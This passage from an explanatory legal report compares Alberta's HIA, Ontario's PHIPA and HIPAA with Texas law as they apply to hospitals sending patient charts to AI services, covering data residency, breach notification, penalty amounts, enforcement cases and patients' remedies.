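The claim is strongest on review before launch, at least in Alberta. The Houston hospital's analysis covers security, and the hospital may never share it with anyone outside, while the Calgary hospital must justify each use of the information to a regulator. Canadian law also limits the collection of health information, which HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not. That limit matters less for discharge summaries because the hospital already has the chart.

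Alberta is also the strictest of the three on training with identifiable charts, but its test for de-identified data, as written, is looser than HIPAA's. A vendor that wants to train on old discharge summaries might therefore find Alberta's definition easier to meet than HIPAA's checklist. Regulations under the amended HIA could close that gap.

Ontario requires notice of breaches in more cases than HIPAA does, but HIPAA sets a firmer deadline. Goodis describes a ransomware attack that temporarily locked patient data at SickKids, a Toronto children's hospital. The hospital argued that it did not have to notify patients because the attackers had never viewed or copied anything. The commissioner ruled that encrypting the data was itself an unauthorised use, and a court upheld the ruling. A US hospital in the same position could try to avoid notifying patients by showing a low probability that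 the information was compromised.

The second half of the claim, that a model hosted in the United States risks breaking Canadian rules, is much weaker. The Calgary hospital would break the law if it used the Virginia service without an out-of-province agreement, but the same is true of a service in Toronto. In Nova Scotia the risk is real until the ban ends in April 2027, and in Quebec an unfavourable assessment could stop the transfer. Elsewhere, a hospital that has completed the required paperwork can usually send the chart to Virginia. The Alberta Health Services instruction that Wang and colleagues cite as support covered unapproved programs wherever they ran.

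Wang and colleagues made their comparison only with HIPAA, which has no residency rule and requires no filing. But a Houston hospital must also obey Texas law, which contains the only firm location ban in the nine examples.

AI-specific duties are unsettled in Canada too. In September 2026, the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners issued a joint resolution urging governments to require AI governance frameworks by law for everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health (FPT Privacy Regulators, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research*, 2026). Canadian law therefore probably did not already require this throughout the country.

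#### Mixing up the laws

The claim is hard to test partly because Canadians often confuse the laws involved. In an annual report article, CPSA called Scribeberry more secure than "the USA-based ChatGPT" because it complied with "provincial privacy legislation". The college gave HIPAA, which is American, and PIPEDA, which is federal, as examples. It did not mention the HIA, the provincial law that its own members have to follow.

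The comparison with ChatGPT was also doubtful, because Scribeberry was sending transcripts to OpenAI by May 2025. A doctor who trusted the article might have accepted a vendor's HIPAA statement and never filed a PIA or signed an information manager agreement.

### Penalties and enforcement

The American penalties are far larger. The Canadian amounts below are in Canadian dollars.

| Law | Who imposes the penalty | Maximum | Recent penalties and settlements |
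|---|---|---|---|
| HIA | A court, after a prosecution | $200,000 for an individual, $1 million for others | $12,000 (December 2024), $2,000 (early 2025) |
| PHIPA, administrative penalty | The privacy commissioner | $50,000 for an individual, $500,000 for an organisation | $5,000 and $7,500 (August 2025), $2,000 (April 2026) |
| HIPAA | The US health department (HHS) | About US$2.1 million a year for repeated violations of one provision | US$3 million (January 2025), US$1.5 million (February 2025) |

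#### Alberta

CBA Alberta (2021), the provincial lawyers' association, reported the maximum fines under the HIA after the legislature raised them. Courts have imposed much smaller fines. In December 2024, a court fined a former Alberta Health Services employee $12,000, or 6 per cent of the maximum for an individual, for falsifying the COVID-19 immunisation records of nearly 200 people. That was the third-largest fine in the history of the Act, according to Alberta OIPC's *Court case concludes in sentencing for offence under Health Information Act* (2024).

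Prosecutions are also slow and rare. *Fine probation issued for illegal access to health information* (2022) reports 20 convictions by February 2022, about one for each year the Act had been in force. Alberta OIPC's *Former Alberta Health Services employee fined for unauthorized disclosure of health information* (2025) describes a hospital secretary who disclosed sensitive information in 2020, including details of an infectious disease, which led to someone receiving harassing text messages. More than four years later, the secretary pleaded guilty and paid $2,000. Commissioner McLeod concluded that the law does not effectively deter snooping and again asked for the power to impose penalties directly.

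#### Ontario

Ontario's privacy commissioner has been able to impose administrative monetary penalties since January 2024. It first did so in August 2025, which was also the first time any Canadian privacy commissioner had issued such a penalty, according to DWW's *First administrative monetary penalty issued by a Canadian privacy commissioner*. A Windsor pediatrician had searched five hospitals' shared record system to find newborn boys, then contacted their parents to sell circumcisions at a private clinic. The commissioner ordered the doctor to pay $5,000 and the clinic $7,500.

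The clinic had no privacy management program and had put no limits on what the doctor could do with patient information (Kapur, 2026, *Information And Privacy Commissioner Orders $2,000 Penalty*). Professional discipline probably hurt the doctor, a pediatrician, more than the fine did. In July 2026, a tribunal suspended the doctor for eight months and ordered $6,000 in costs (Carolino, 2026, *Ontario doctor suspended for eight months for soliciting circumcision services*).

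The second penalty was $2,000, for a clerk at a children's hospital in Ottawa who had looked up 436 patients. The commissioner set it lower than the doctor's because the clerk had made no money and had already lost the job. The commissioner made no order against the hospital because it had contained the breach, told the patients and reported it promptly. An Ontario hospital that discovers a chart in a consumer chatbot could reasonably expect similar treatment if it acts quickly. For example, the hospital whose liver rounds Otter.ai recorded received eight recommendations rather than an order.

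Ontario can still prosecute serious offences in court, where the maximum fine for an individual is $200,000, as Mondaq's *Snooping will cost you* notes.

#### The United States

HHS has penalised organisations much more heavily, mostly for weak security. The medical supplier Solara paid US$3 million in January 2025 after a phishing attack, and the next month HHS ordered the glasses retailer Warby Parker to pay US$1.5 million after intruders got into customer accounts. The closest precedent for an AI tool used without a contract is still the 2016 Oregon Health & Science University settlement, which cost the university US$2.7 million and covered stolen devices as well as the missing BAA.

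Such penalties are rare, however. By October 2024, HHS had received more than 374,000 complaints since 2003 and had ended 152 cases with a settlement or penalty. Those cases brought in almost US$145 million, an average of about US$950,000 each. A Houston hospital therefore faces a small chance of a very large bill, while a Calgary hospital is certain to have paperwork but unlikely to pay much.

Texas adds its own penalties for storing records abroad. The attorney general can seek up to US$5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and US$25,000 for each knowing one. The limit rises to US$250,000 if the hospital knowingly used patient information for financial gain. Licensing bodies can also act after three violations. The law has no rule for counting violations. If a hospital negligently kept 10,000 charts in Montreal, the maximum could be US$5,000 or US$50 million, depending on whether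 a court counted one violation or one per chart.

It is hard to predict how actively Texas will enforce the storage rule. *Texas AG sues Epic* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a suit that relies partly on the same law, but it concerns parents' access to their children's records. Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the suit, is leaving office. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, plans to review all of Paxton's lawsuits.

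### What patients can do

Patients in all three cities can complain to a regulator, but their chances of compensation differ. In Alberta, a complaint can lead to a binding order. Mathews Dinsdale's *Pharmacist Accessed and Disclosed Employee’s Health Information Without Authorization* describes a 2026 case in which the commissioner's office ordered a pharmacist to stop misusing an employee's health information and to put safeguards in place. OIPC Alberta's list of patients' rights under the HIA does not include damages, so a patient who wants money would have to rely on other law.

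Ontario patients have a clearer route. Once the commissioner's order is final, PHIPA lets them sue for actual harm, and a court can add up to $10,000 for mental anguish if the violation was wilful or reckless. They can also sue a snooper under the common law. If hackers steal charts from the model vendor, a claim is harder to win, because Ontario's Court of Appeal held in 2022 that an organisation does not commit the tort of intrusion when outsiders break into its database. Patients would probably have to prove negligence and a real loss.

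HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. A Houston patient can complain to HHS, normally within 180 days of learning of the problem, and Texas agencies must investigate credible allegations under the state's record law. To seek compensation, the patient would have to sue under state law, for example for negligence.

Patients can use these remedies only if they know where their information went. The Calgary hospital has to notify patients that an automated system will process their information. The Houston hospital may not have to mention the tool unless the tool makes treatment recommendations. HIPAA entitles patients to a list of certain disclosures of their information, but the list leaves out disclosures made for treatment, so the model vendor would not normally appear on it.
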